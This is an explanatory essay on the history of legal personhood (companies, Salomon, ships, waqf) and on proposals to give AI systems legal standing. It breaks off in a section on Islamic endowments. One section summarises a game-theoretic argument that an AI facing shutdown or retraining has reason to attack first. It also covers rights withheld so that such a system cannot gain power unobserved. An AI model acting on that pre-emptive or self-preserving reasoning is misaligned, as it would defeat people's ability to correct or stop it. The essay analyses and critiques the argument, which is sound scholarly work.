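# What the History of Legal Persons Implies for Giving AI Systems Legal Standing

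## Legal persons and what the status does

A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, but so are companies, universities, towns and states, which own property, owe money and go to court as themselves. Lawyers call these non-human holders juristic persons. The category is still growing. Indian courts have recognised Hindu deities as legal persons, New Zealand's parliament has recognised a river, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". Scholars had largely stopped arguing about the nature of companies by the later twentieth century, but proposals to include AI systems have revived the argument. Advocates of these proposals often cite the company as a precedent, so it helps to know what a company's status includes.

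### The incidents of personality

Legal personality consists of separate powers and burdens, such as owning property, making contracts, suing, or answering for a crime. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls these "incidents" in *Legal Personhood* (2023). Companies and adult human beings hold all or nearly all of them, but on Kurki's account no single incident is indispensable, and a legislature can grant one without the rest.

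An infant has legal rights but cannot exercise them herself. She can own a house, inherit money and receive compensation for an injury, and nobody can own her. But someone else signs contracts and instructs lawyers for her, and she is not legally responsible for harm she causes. Kurki calls this passive personality. She is a legal person throughout childhood, but gains the power to decide in stages. Under the Finnish statute on religious freedom, for example, parents choose a small child's religious community. From the age of twelve, the child can block a change. From fifteen, she can join or leave a community with her parents' written consent, and as an adult she decides alone.

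A company's legal position is almost the opposite. It owns, borrows, sues and pays tax from the day it is registered, always through people who sign for it, but it has no body or liberty to protect, and its members may wind it up when it no longer suits them. As Lamoreaux and Novak write in their introduction to a volume on the history of American corporations, these corporations could always hold property and sue in their own name, but they never acquired all the rights that human beings have.

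American admiralty law treats a ship as a legal person only in that it can be a defendant. A fuel supplier with an unpaid bill can sue the vessel itself. A marshal arrests it in port, and if nobody posts security, the court sells it and pays the supplier from the proceeds. The ship owns nothing and makes no contracts, and it remains somebody's property throughout.

Legal standing, the capacity to bring or defend a case in one's own name, is one of many legal attributes a person can have. An infant has standing but needs someone else to exercise it. A legislature could give an AI system standing without the right to hold a bank account, or the reverse.

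Lawyers disagree about how many incidents make a legal person. The most common definition, which Kurki rejects, counts anything that holds or can hold a right or duty as a legal person. Kurki objects that animal-welfare statutes already give animals rights of a sort, and that courts in the American South tried enslaved people for crimes and heard their appeals, though lawyers counted neither group as persons. Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham* (2021), replies that a simpler rule explains the same cases, namely that a legal person is whatever holds fundamental rights, meaning strong rights that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that a thing can hold some rights and still fall well short of full legal personhood. So calling an AI system a legal person tells us very little unless we also list the incidents it would hold.

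### Whose creditors can take what

The effects of legal personhood that involve the most money concern debts. Suppose Anna and Boris own a furniture workshop in equal shares. It has machinery and stock worth £100,000 and owes a timber supplier £40,000, so each half is worth £30,000. Anna also owes a bank £50,000 on a private loan and has no other property.

If the law treats the workshop as just two people who own machines together, half the machines are Anna's and the bank can seize them. The workshop then loses £50,000 of equipment but still owes the supplier £40,000, so Boris's stake falls from £30,000 to £10,000, even though he borrowed nothing.

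Entity shielding prevents this by stopping an owner's private creditors from seizing or breaking up the entity's assets. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, grade it by strength. Weak entity shielding puts the supplier ahead of the bank but still lets the bank force a sale. If the machines fetch only £70,000 at auction, the supplier gets £40,000, and the bank and Boris get £15,000 each. Strong entity shielding, the rule for modern business corporations, also stops the bank from forcing a sale. The bank can take Anna's shares and collect her dividends, but the business keeps its machines. Complete entity shielding, which protects charities and charitable trusts, gives private creditors of the managers or beneficiaries no claim on the assets at all.

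Owner shielding, better known as limited liability, prevents the entity's creditors from reaching its owners' private assets. Suppose the workshop fails with £10,000 in hand and the same £40,000 debt, and Boris owns a house. Owner shielding leaves the supplier with a £30,000 loss that it could otherwise recover from the house.

Anna and Boris could arrange a good deal of owner shielding themselves by writing into the timber contract that the supplier may claim only against the workshop's assets. Many English joint-stock companies did this before limited liability became the default rule, and advertised it by putting "limited" in their names. Entity shielding would require a waiver in every personal loan that either of them ever signed. Each waiver would make the loan more expensive for the one who signed it, while both would benefit from the workshop's cheaper credit. Each would therefore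 be tempted to leave the waiver out, and the other would have little chance of finding out. Because entity shielding needs a rule that binds creditors who never agreed to it, Hansmann and colleagues regard it, rather than limited liability, as the defining feature of a legal entity. They argue that firms have prospered without limited liability, whereas significant modern enterprises without entity shielding are largely unknown.

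They allow one exception to the contractual route. A pedestrian hit by the workshop's van has signed no contract, so only the law can limit liability to the pedestrian. This exception could matter more than the contractual route for AI systems, because their accidents may harm strangers.

At least one prominent firm did operate without entity shielding. The Şirket-i Hayriye, a marine transport company founded in Istanbul in 1851, had 2,000 tradable shares and no legal personality. Kuran (2005), in *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law*, points out that the creditors of any one shareholder could have forced the company to liquidate. He supposes that the patronage of the sultan, its largest shareholder, kept such creditors away, but few businesses could count on such patronage.

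### Salomon's boots

Separate personality and limited liability are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because they so often occur together. An English bankruptcy of the 1890s shows the difference.

Aron Salomon made boots in Whitechapel, London. In 1892 he sold the business, which was then solvent, to a company whose seven shareholders were himself, his wife, a daughter and four sons. The price on paper exceeded £39,000, which one of the judges attributed to the "sanguine expectations of a fond owner". Salomon took £20,000 in shares, which gave him 20,001 of the 20,007 issued, and £10,000 in debentures, which are loan notes secured on the company's assets. After strikes and a slump, the company failed within about a year. Edmund Broderip, who had lent £5,000 on the security of the debentures, recovered his money first. That left about £1,055, while the company owed its unsecured creditors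 £7,733. Salomon claimed the £1,055 ahead of them because he owned the debentures.

The trial judge thought the company was just an alias for Salomon and ordered him to cover the whole £7,733. The Court of Appeal agreed on the result and called the arrangement a scheme contrary to the true meaning of the Companies Act 1862. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897).

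Salomon's claim to the £1,055 depended on separate personality. Nobody can be his own creditor, so he could claim as one only if the company was separate from him, and Lord Macnaghten held that it was "at law a different person altogether" from those who had formed it. Whether he had to pay the £7,733 depended on limited liability, which does not follow from separate personality. Under the 1862 Act, as Lord Watson noted, seven people could form a company "with or without limited liability". An unlimited company was just as much a body corporate, though its members had to make good its debts. The lower courts had also treated the company as distinct from Salomon, and still ordered him to pay. Separate personality did defeat the argument that the business had never stopped being Salomon's own, but the cap on what he had to contribute came from the Act.

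Parliament could have granted legal personality without limited liability, and a legislature dealing with AI systems has the same choice. It could let a system hold money and appear in court while leaving the system's developers, owners and operators liable for whatever it cannot pay.

The judges defended the result on the ground that creditors choose whom they deal with. Lord Herschell remarked that nobody need trust a limited company unless he pleases, and Lord Watson thought that creditors who never looked at the public register had themselves to blame. This is a fair answer to a leather merchant who supplied on credit, but not to the pedestrian hit by the van, who never chose to deal with the company.

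The decision left room for an exception. Lord Watson was willing to assume that members who used steps the Act permitted to defraud outsiders would be personally liable, though he found no such fraud in this case. Veil piercing is a court's use of such an exception to set limited liability aside and make the people behind an entity pay. The remedy is uncertain. In *Creasey v Breachwood Motors* (1992), an employee won a judgment against a company whose assets had already gone to a second company with the same directors and shareholders. The judge let him enforce it against the second company, but the Court of Appeal disapproved of that ruling six years later.

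### Theories of the corporation

Lawyers have proposed three main theories of what a company is. On the fiction or state-grant theory, a company exists because the law creates it. Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court took this view in 1819, when he called the corporation an "artificial being" that is invisible, intangible and has no existence outside the law. On the aggregate theory, the company is shorthand for its members, and its rights and duties are really theirs. The real-entity theory, championed by the German jurist Otto von Gierke, holds that an organised group has a will of its own, which the law recognises rather than creates.

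The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, argued that theories of what a company is grew out of political struggles and have served every side. Pope Innocent IV, in the thirteenth century, used the fiction theory to explain why a cathedral chapter could not be excommunicated, since it had neither body nor will. The ban then fell on each of its members. The grant theory came from the rising national states, which saw guilds and religious orders as rivals and insisted that such bodies held only the powers the state gave them. By Dewey's day, the real-entity theory was used both by people who wanted trade unions to be liable for damage and by people who wanted to protect unions from outside control. This history gives reasons to distrust the answers for AI systems that each theory seems to provide. If a company is a grant, the state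 can make the same grant to software. If it is an aggregate, the analogy fails because software has no members. If it is a real entity, the answer depends on whether the software has a will.

Courts and legislators "do their work without such agreement". Dewey concluded that in law, "person" means what the law makes it mean. He proposed defining the legal subject by the consequences of ascribing rights and duties to it. Trees and molecules behave the same whether or not anyone ascribes rights to them, but some bodies, human and corporate, act differently depending on the rights and duties they have.

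Dewey anticipated the objection that judges without a theory simply improvise. Kurki raises a different one. A legislature can enact what it likes, but scholars may still ask whether the enactment did what it claimed to do, and it is hard to see what making a sip of coffee a legal person would mean. For Kurki, a legal person must at least have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. That may be right as philosophy, but Dewey's test is more useful for deciding who answers for harm, because it focuses on conduct. Making a river a legal person doesn't change how it flows, but its guardians and polluters may behave quite differently. Whether an AI system would act differently because it could be in debt is a factual question, and the answer may vary from system to system. Its backers would be much more likely to act differently.

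### Usefulness and moral worth

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes two kinds of reasons for granting legal personhood. Instrumental reasons appeal to usefulness. For example, trade is simpler when a company has its own name and assets. Inherent reasons appeal to the moral worth of the entity itself, and they are why an infant is a legal person whether or not that is useful.

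The reason for granting an AI legal personhood affects what the status includes. According to Kurki's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), only an AI that matters for its own sake could hold purely passive personality, as an infant does. Any other AI would have to qualify through what it can do, such as by administering a project that humans had defined. Therefore, if an AI is made a legal person only because the status is useful, nothing justifies the status when it fails to serve its purpose.

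Chesterman doubts that legal personality would work for AI systems. He argues that most legal systems could grant it, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to collect from the car, which might own nothing. He thinks companies are a poor precedent because a company is a collection of human beings and its decisions can be traced to them.

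That contrast is too simple. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, and neither does a waqf, an Islamic endowment whose founder may have been dead for centuries. Both have managers and, at least on paper, someone who can hold those managers to account.

### Four questions about accountability

For a juristic person, then, accountability comes down to four questions:

1. Who speaks for the entity?
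2. Whose assets pay when it owes?
3. Who checks the managers?
4. How does the status end?

Salomon's company is a mixed example. Its directors, Salomon and two of his sons, spoke for it. Creditors could be paid only from its own assets, and secured lenders came first. Salomon could outvote everyone else, so the main check on him was the public register, which the creditors had not used. But the company's end was orderly. A court appointed a liquidator, who then spoke for the company and sued Salomon in its name. The claim failed, but someone independent of Salomon had the power to bring it.

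When a ship is sued, its owner usually appears to defend it, claims are paid from the ship's value, the court keeps custody of the ship, and a judicial sale extinguishes the old claims. A parent speaks for an infant, a court can replace the parent, and the arrangement ends when the child becomes an adult. None of this follows from the word "person", so each part had to come from a separate rule.

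The question for AI systems is whether legal personality would give the people they harm better answers to these four questions, or would mainly help the systems' backers avoid responsibility. Companies alone cannot settle it, because modern company law already supplies so many of the answers. If Kuran is right that classical Islamic law recognised only natural persons, that tradition is especially instructive, because its jurists still had to accommodate endowments and public treasuries that outlived everyone who ran them.

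No single kind of evidence is enough. Legal texts record what jurists thought permissible, but a rule that managers must account to a judge does not prove that they did. Economic history is closer to practice, but the Ottoman and English economies differed in many ways besides company law, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. Court rulings provide facts and reasons, but only for disputes that someone could afford to litigate. Economic models isolate the incentives of limited liability by making many simplifying assumptions, and the data used to test them come from firms whose owners are people with money to lose. Surveys and experiments can show whom the public blames when an AI system does harm, but not who would pay. The only direct evidence is the short record of AI systems in courts and statutes.

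## Proposals to make AI systems legal persons

No AI system had become a legal person anywhere by November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for autonomous systems. Legislators and scholars have proposed several forms of legal personhood for AI. Some want accident victims to be able to sue the AI system itself. Others want AI systems to own property so that they have a reason to avoid conflict. The proposals also draw on different precedents, and the choice of precedent often determines who would pay for a harm.

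### The European Parliament's electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself, so it asked the European Commission to study a list of options before drafting a law. The last option, in paragraph 59(f), was to create a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that the status might also cover robots that make their own decisions or deal independently with third parties.

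Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues describe two worries behind this proposal in *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018). Victims might struggle to prove what had caused an injury, and they might not know whom to sue when a robot combined technology from several suppliers. The paper treats the suggested status as comparable to a company's.

The only incident of legal personhood that Parliament clearly assigned to the robot was the duty to pay. Paragraph 59(f) did not mention the power to own property, which a robot would need in order to pay. The money would have had to come from other options in the same paragraph. These included compulsory insurance, modelled on car insurance and bought by producers or owners, and a compensation fund that would also pay when insurance did not. A public register would have linked each robot to its fund by an individual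 number, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund's limits and contributors.

In paragraph 59(c), Parliament separately suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund, or jointly bought insurance, might have limited liability in return. It could therefore have capped their liability without creating electronic persons, just as the Companies Act in Salomon's day allowed companies without limited liability.

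In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics urged the Commission, in an open letter, to reject legal personhood for robots. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing legal model fitted. A status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights. A company needs people to represent and direct it, and a trust needs a trustee, so under either model a human being would still be responsible in the end. This last point rules out a robot that answers entirely for itself, but not one with a human manager, and the resolution left it unclear which of the two Parliament had in mind.

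The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reported in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group imagined a fully autonomous car that was liable in place of its operator. Somebody would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or give it assets. If the insurance and assets did not cover the damage, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car, and courts would soon be asked to pierce an "electronic veil". If they provided the same compensation that victims already received under ordinary liability and insurance rules, the car's personality would be a formality. This is the most effective argument from the European debate, though it assumes that an operator can be found.

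Parliament came round to the same view on 20 October 2020. In a new resolution on civil liability for AI, it dropped the idea of an electronic person, finding legal personality unnecessary because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It wanted operators of high-risk systems to be insured and strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, but it still limited what they would pay, capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury.

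The European Commission never drafted a law on electronic persons, but some accounts imply that it did. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, cites the legal scholar Joffrey Baeyaert for the statement that the EU withdrew both its electronic personhood proposal and its AI Liability Directive. The Commission did withdraw the directive, a 2022 draft that would have made it easier to prove claims over AI.

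### An empty defendant

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the fullest early case against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could create such persons but object to the consequences. A manufacturer could present its machine as the party responsible for the damage. The victim would then win a judgment against a defendant that owned nothing, while the people who built and profited from the machine avoided liability. In their view, the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighs the very uncertain moral interests that the status might protect.

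Chesterman, whose example of the self-driving car with no assets makes the same point, restated the argument in 2026 for more capable systems. He argues that engineers and developers would take the place of shareholders, programming autonomy into a system and then disclaiming control over it. He also argues that commerce does not need the new status. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, already gives effect to contracts that software concludes on someone's behalf, without treating the software as a person. Chesterman would instead require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against harm. He concedes that a legislature could build corporate structures for AI systems if it needed them, provided that any limit on liability was open and subject to the rules that bind other companies.

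The strength of the objection depends on whether the system's liability replaces that of its backers or is added to it. Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist, who wins £300,000 in damages. The robot has £20,000, and its manufacturer is solvent. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist is left £280,000 short. If the manufacturer remains liable as well, the cyclist can collect the full amount, and the robot's legal personality has done no harm. But a manufacturer would have little reason to fund a second defendant unless this reduced its own liability, so it would presumably ask for the robot's liability to replace its own.

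Zevenbergen and colleagues expect the same shift of liability and add that it would weaken the incentive to test a system before releasing it. They also doubt that victims lack remedies. Under strict product liability, someone injured by an autonomous car can often sue the manufacturer without showing which component failed or that anyone was negligent. The manufacturer then has a reason to find the fault and recover the money from its software supplier. For harms that product liability does not usually cover, such as a financial program losing its clients' money, they suggest borrowing from the rules on ultrahazardous activities, animals, or employers' responsibility for their staff.

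They set four conditions for AI personhood:

- **Technological:** the law must be able to say where one AI system ends and another begins.
- **Economic:** its supporters must identify who would gain, how society would benefit and what the costs to others would be.
- **Legal:** there must be evidence that current law is inadequate, and safeguards against abuse by powerful interests.
- **Moral:** the system must be able to suffer in some form and to reason about its own existence and duties.

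The abstract of their paper adds a social condition concerning AI systems that people cannot tell apart from humans. They found that none of the four conditions was met in 2018. The moral condition looks too strict for a status granted because it is useful, and they note that legal and economic efficiency is a common justification for treating companies as legal persons.

Their technological condition is harder to dismiss. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview from a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan asked what would count as one AI. It might be a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), the weights together with the software around them, or each new conversation. Salib, a law professor who favours rights for AI systems,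 thought the answer very unclear. He would choose whichever unit kept the technical and legal costs lowest.

### What a separate defendant could add

The case for making an AI system a legal person is strongest when the people behind it are hard to find or have disappeared. Someone injured by a faulty product can sue the company that made it without finding out which employee made the mistake. But an AI agent may combine one firm's model, another firm's adaptations and a third firm's data, with nobody clearly in charge. If the agent had a registered name and address, the victim would at least know where to send the claim.

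Legal personality could also protect money set aside for victims. Suppose a developer fails with £1 million in the bank, which it had meant to keep for accident claims. It has unsecured debts of £9 million to lenders and £1 million to an injured customer. The creditors share the money in proportion to what they are owed, so the customer receives £100,000. If a separate AI entity with entity shielding had owned the £1 million, the lenders could not have claimed it, and the customer would have recovered in full.

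That is an advantage, but an insurance policy or a trust can also provide it. In England, for example, a victim can claim directly against an insolvent defendant's liability insurer. The example therefore supports setting money aside, but does not settle whether the AI system should own it.

Several proposals combine a separate legal entity with a source of money to compensate victims. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame in AI systems, describes one in which the AI would be a limited-liability person required to carry insurance, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. The insurer would pay up to the policy's limit, and the victim would bear any loss above it unless the creators' conduct was egregious. Creators who were merely careless would pay at most a higher premium.

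The "A-corps" proposed in *How to Count AIs* (2026) would leave owners more exposed to liability. An A-corp is a limited-liability entity through which a human owner deploys AI agents, and the law might eventually require anyone deploying a capable agent to use one. The register would then list companies, which are easy to count, so it would matter less what makes up a single AI. The A-corp would be the first to pay for harm, but existing legal doctrines would still make its owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented it. *How to Count AIs* argues that where prevention was impracticable, making the owner pay would not deter anything. This is a sound point about deterrence, but it leaves out compensation. Someone still bears the loss, and the owner who earns money from the agent is usually better placed than a stranger to insure against it. The proposal does allow that experience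 may justify making owners pay more often.

None of this helps if the owner is gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay its own server bills and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it eventually causes harm, the victim has no operator to sue. The law has a partial answer, since a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. But heirs may not know that the agent exists, and an owner who hides behind anonymous companies leaves no record connecting them to it.

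### Something to lose

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) is concerned less with accidents than with large-scale conflict between people and AI systems. It considers systems that can carry out long plans, anticipate how people will respond, and pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. A developer who discovers the conflicting goals has good reason to switch the system off or retrain it. Because the system can foresee this, it has a reason to act first.

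They model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking whatever the other does, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack, although each would get more if both held back.

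Salib and Goldstein consider several ways to prevent conflict between humans and AI systems. Threatening penalties would achieve little, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear. AI systems could not rely on a right not to be switched off, because people could withdraw it later and would gain by doing so. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the claim.

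Small contracts do not have this problem. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and an ordinary court could enforce the contract. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total passes 5,000, more than a surprise attack would bring, so continued trade becomes the better plan.

The result is weaker than it first appears. Rights would make peace possible and signal that people intended to keep it, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. The calculation also ignores discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. They say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth a fixed fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless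 series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. A one-in-a-thousand chance at every exchange that trade will end for good would make attack the better choice again. Larger gains from trade would relax the limit, and the figures are only illustrative. Still, trade could end for ordinary reasons, such as a newer model replacing the system. Salib conceded on AXRP that the model's simplifications, including the missing discount rate, would all be false in the real world.

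They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, with the due process needed to enforce those rights. They would withhold any right to reproduce or self-improve, and any comprehensive right to privacy, because each could help a system gain power unobserved. They take no firm position on political rights. AI systems would also have duties, which might include logging their use of computing power and sharing copies of their weights with regulators. Fines would depend on how far a breach helped the system escape control, because a dangerous breach may do no immediate damage.

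Salib and Goldstein's precedent is the business corporation, which they describe as a non-human agent that already holds these rights and may have goals of its own. The comparison is loose because human directors exercise a company's rights, and shareholders can usually replace those directors, whereas the AI they propose would exercise its rights itself.

Salib said on AXRP that the AI system would mostly be the one to pay for a harm it caused. He argued that once the law allowed a system to pursue its own plans, its developer could do little to change its behaviour, so making the developer pay for everything would be pointless. A developer who had trained the system negligently could still be liable, and the law could make the developer and the system each liable for the full amount.

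Filan said that a newly released system might have no money, and suggested requiring it to buy insurance from its developer. Salib worried that the developer could then charge almost any price, because the system would have to buy from it. He suggested that the law might instead deny such systems bankruptcy, so that they would pay off judgments from later earnings. That could work for a system that keeps earning, though the victim would have to wait. Filan noted that better models may soon make an older one uncompetitive, in which case it might never earn the money.

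Salib also suggested that a system could pay its developer perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had received a capped return. Combined with his view of liability, this would put the developer in much the same position as a shareholder in a limited company, drawing income from an entity that pays for most of its own harms. The developer's liability for negligence would then be the main protection against the danger that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared, that people would use AI systems to shield themselves from liability.

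### Personality in separate pieces

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat personality as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble. This resembles Kurki's account of incidents, but they put more weight on how freely the pieces can be rearranged. They ask which obligations it would be useful to attach to an AI system and how people could identify, contact and sanction it, and they set aside the question of what the system is by nature.

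Proposals to make AI systems legal persons draw on different precedents for different uses. For an AI agent that has outlived its owner, the precedent is ships, which courts can arrest and sell. For an AI that has looked after a community's stories and language for generations, it is New Zealand's Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor. The agent would mainly have responsibilities, while people would mainly owe duties to the community's AI.

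Their rules on harm depend on whether the agent has a known owner. If it does, the agent could be required to hold registered capital or insurance, an idea they take from the peculium, the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. The master's liability was limited to the value of the fund. They do not say whether a modern owner's liability would also be limited, which determines whether a badly injured victim could recover damages beyond that amount.

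If no owner can be found, the agent would be the defendant. A court could seize its operating capital or cancel the registration it would need to trade lawfully. The main difficulty is that an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start a "phoenix" company to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent identities, deposits that an agent would forfeit for misconduct, and records of which agent created which. Providers of the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered agents. Alternatively, each agent could be required to have supervisors and an organisation willing to vouch for it, who would face milder sanctions if it caused harm.

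The comparison with a ship fails when a victim needs compensation. A court can sell a ship to pay the victim, but a copy of widely available software may be worth nothing. The agent's registration would also have no resale value if it were permanently tied to that agent, as it would have to be to stop agents from escaping their records. Cancelling the registration might stop the agent, but only a deposit or an insurance policy would pay the victim's hospital bill, and someone must fund it before the harm occurs. The people most determined to hide are the least likely to register, and anyone can run a downloaded model on a private computer without a provider's permission.

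### Fictional persons and legal identity

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the elements of legal personhood cannot be combined so freely. They distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can reduce their rights or dissolve them when policy requires. Human beings exist independently of the law, which recognises them by giving them a legal identity. That identity carries rights that a state may not take away for convenience, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. They see no path from one kind to the other, because a company never becomes a human being, however many rights it acquires. On their view, corporate status would therefore not be a cautious first step towards full recognition of an AI system.

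They also read the precedents differently from Leibo and colleagues. They argue that hearing a case against a ship lets a court reach owners who are absent or unknown, but gives the ship no standing. When a river or idol is involved, they argue, the legal person is an organisation of people with duties towards it. A legislature can abolish that organisation by statute, but not the river. On this reading, the law in these precedents reorganises human responsibilities, which offers little support for holding a machine itself responsible.

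They choose a legal status by whether it would keep the law coherent, meaning that its rules and decisions would still make sense together. They conclude that today's systems, including chatbots, should remain objects, with the people and companies behind a system paying for the harm it does. For a limited class of future systems that closely resemble human beings, they tentatively favour legal identity. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, none of which the law allows with an object. They think corporate status would be neither durable nor suitable for such cases.

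Alexander and colleagues argue persuasively that the two kinds of status have different sources, but the boundary between them has moved before. Abolition turned people the law had treated as property into recognised persons, and a legislature could likewise replace an AI's corporate status with a legal identity. The distinction matters more for liability. A court can pierce a company's veil to reach its shareholders, and a state can dissolve the company. If the ordinary rules for adult human beings applied to an AI with a legal identity, it would pay from its own property. It would have no shareholders, and the state could not end its status for failure to pay. Its developer would presumably be liable only for the developer's own fault. A status meant to protect the AI could leave its victims worse off than corporate status would.

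The proposal in *Against Coercion* (2026) would make this problem worse. It would give advanced AI systems ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, and these rights would be no more transferable than a human's right to bodily integrity. Creditors could not seize these assets, which are the only ones such a system would be certain to own, so its victims could collect a judgment only from whatever other property it had.

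According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), any scheme of AI rights worth considering would preserve people's right to state protection from AI harms. That right gives a state grounds to limit what an AI person may do, but it does not by itself compensate someone already injured.

The table compares the main proposals on the four questions about accountability. The entries for A-corps and legal identity assume that the ordinary rules for companies and adult humans would apply.

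| Proposal | Who speaks for it? | Whose assets pay? | Who checks? | How does the status end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person (European Parliament, 2017) | Not specified | Insurance or a fund; contributors might have limited liability | A public register discloses the fund; no supervisor named | Not specified |
| No new person (Chesterman) | The person or company responsible for the system | That person's or company's, backed by financial security | Courts and regulators, under strict duties of oversight | Does not arise |
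| A-corp (*How to Count AIs*) | AI agents acting through a company | The company's; the owners' under existing exceptions | Human owners and the courts | Dissolution of the company |
| Rights of contract, property and suit (Salib and Goldstein) | The AI system | Mostly the system's; the developer's too if negligent | Regulators, through logs and disclosure | Shutdown, as an extreme penalty |
| Registered agent with a known owner (Leibo and colleagues) | The owner or a guardian | Registered capital or insurance; any further liability of the owner left open | Registrar and owner | Loss of registration |
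| Registered agent without an owner (Leibo and colleagues) | The agent | The agent's deposit and operating capital | Registrar, model providers or supervising agents | Loss of registration, though copies may survive |
| Legal identity for some future systems (Alexander and colleagues) | The AI system | The system's own property | Courts, as for adult human beings | The state cannot end it for convenience |

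## What Islamic legal texts say about endowments, treasuries and debts

Muslim jurists had to decide whose money would pay the debts of mosques, public treasuries and dead merchants, and they did so without a companies act or a term for a juristic person. They left many rulings on practical problems, such as who pays for a new roof, and modern scholars have searched these for a general theory. The four Sunni schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi‘i and Hanbali) developed their rulings separately and often disagreed.

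### The capacity to owe

The closest concept to legal personality in classical Islamic law is dhimma, a person's capacity to bear obligations, above all debts. *Utilitarianism and liberal religious approach and Islamic corporations* (Abd Elrahman, 2012) describes it as a presumed container for a person's religious and financial rights and duties. If a cloth merchant borrows 100 dinars, the debt attaches to her dhimma and not to any of her goods, so she can sell all her stock and still owe the money. An owner can sell a camel or pledge it for a loan, but the camel cannot owe anything because it has no dhimma.

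Jurists divide legal capacity in two, as Ashaari, Subri and colleagues explain in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (2026), a Malaysian review of Islamic legal writing on AI. The capacity to bear (ahliyyat al-wujub) lets a person hold rights and owe duties, even if she cannot yet exercise or perform them. The capacity to act (ahliyyat al-ada’) lets her make valid contracts and carry out her duties herself. A newborn has only the first, a position Kurki calls passive personality.

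*An Appraisal of the Split of the Contemporary Muslim Jurists* (Siddiqui and Ibrahim, 2025) cites several leading jurists who tied the capacity to bear rights and duties to intellect, among them al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi, and al-Ghazali. Some also gave a religious reason. Sadr al-Shari‘a traced the capacity to a covenant between God and humankind, and al-Sarakhsi described it as a trust that the mountains refused and human beings accepted. The religious reason explains more, because newborns have the capacity even though they cannot yet reason. A camel or a building must therefore be excluded because of the kind of thing it is, which matters for the argument about AI.

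### A loan for a waqf's roof

Jurists forbade the ordinary sale of endowed (waqf) property, relying on the Prophet's advice to his companion Umar to dedicate a piece of land so that nobody could sell it, inherit it or give it away. The rule protected the endowment but left its manager, the mutawalli, with few ways to raise cash. Suppose a founder endows a house so that its rent of 100 dinars a year pays a teacher. The roof falls in, the tenant leaves, and the repair costs 300 dinars that the mutawalli does not have.

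In *Nimai Chand Addya vs Golam Hossein*, a Calcutta High Court case, Mookerjee and Vincent (1909) translated eleven passages on such problems from Hanafi works of the twelfth to nineteenth centuries. Under the prevailing rule, the mutawalli could borrow only if the loan was necessary, leasing the property would not raise the money, and a qadi (an Islamic judge) gave permission. The income then went to the lender first, so our teacher would receive nothing for three years. A mutawalli who borrowed without authority had to repay the 300 dinars out of his own property. One who spent his own money on the waqf could recover it from the income.

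Hanafi writers disagreed about the permission needed to borrow for an endowment. Abu al-Qasim held that the founder had to authorize the borrowing, whereas Abu al-Layth required the judge's permission. Some later writers excused a mutawalli from this requirement if he lived far from any judge. In the nineteenth century, Ibn ‘Abidin mentioned a view that borrowing for repairs needed no permission, but reported that the school relied on the stricter rule.

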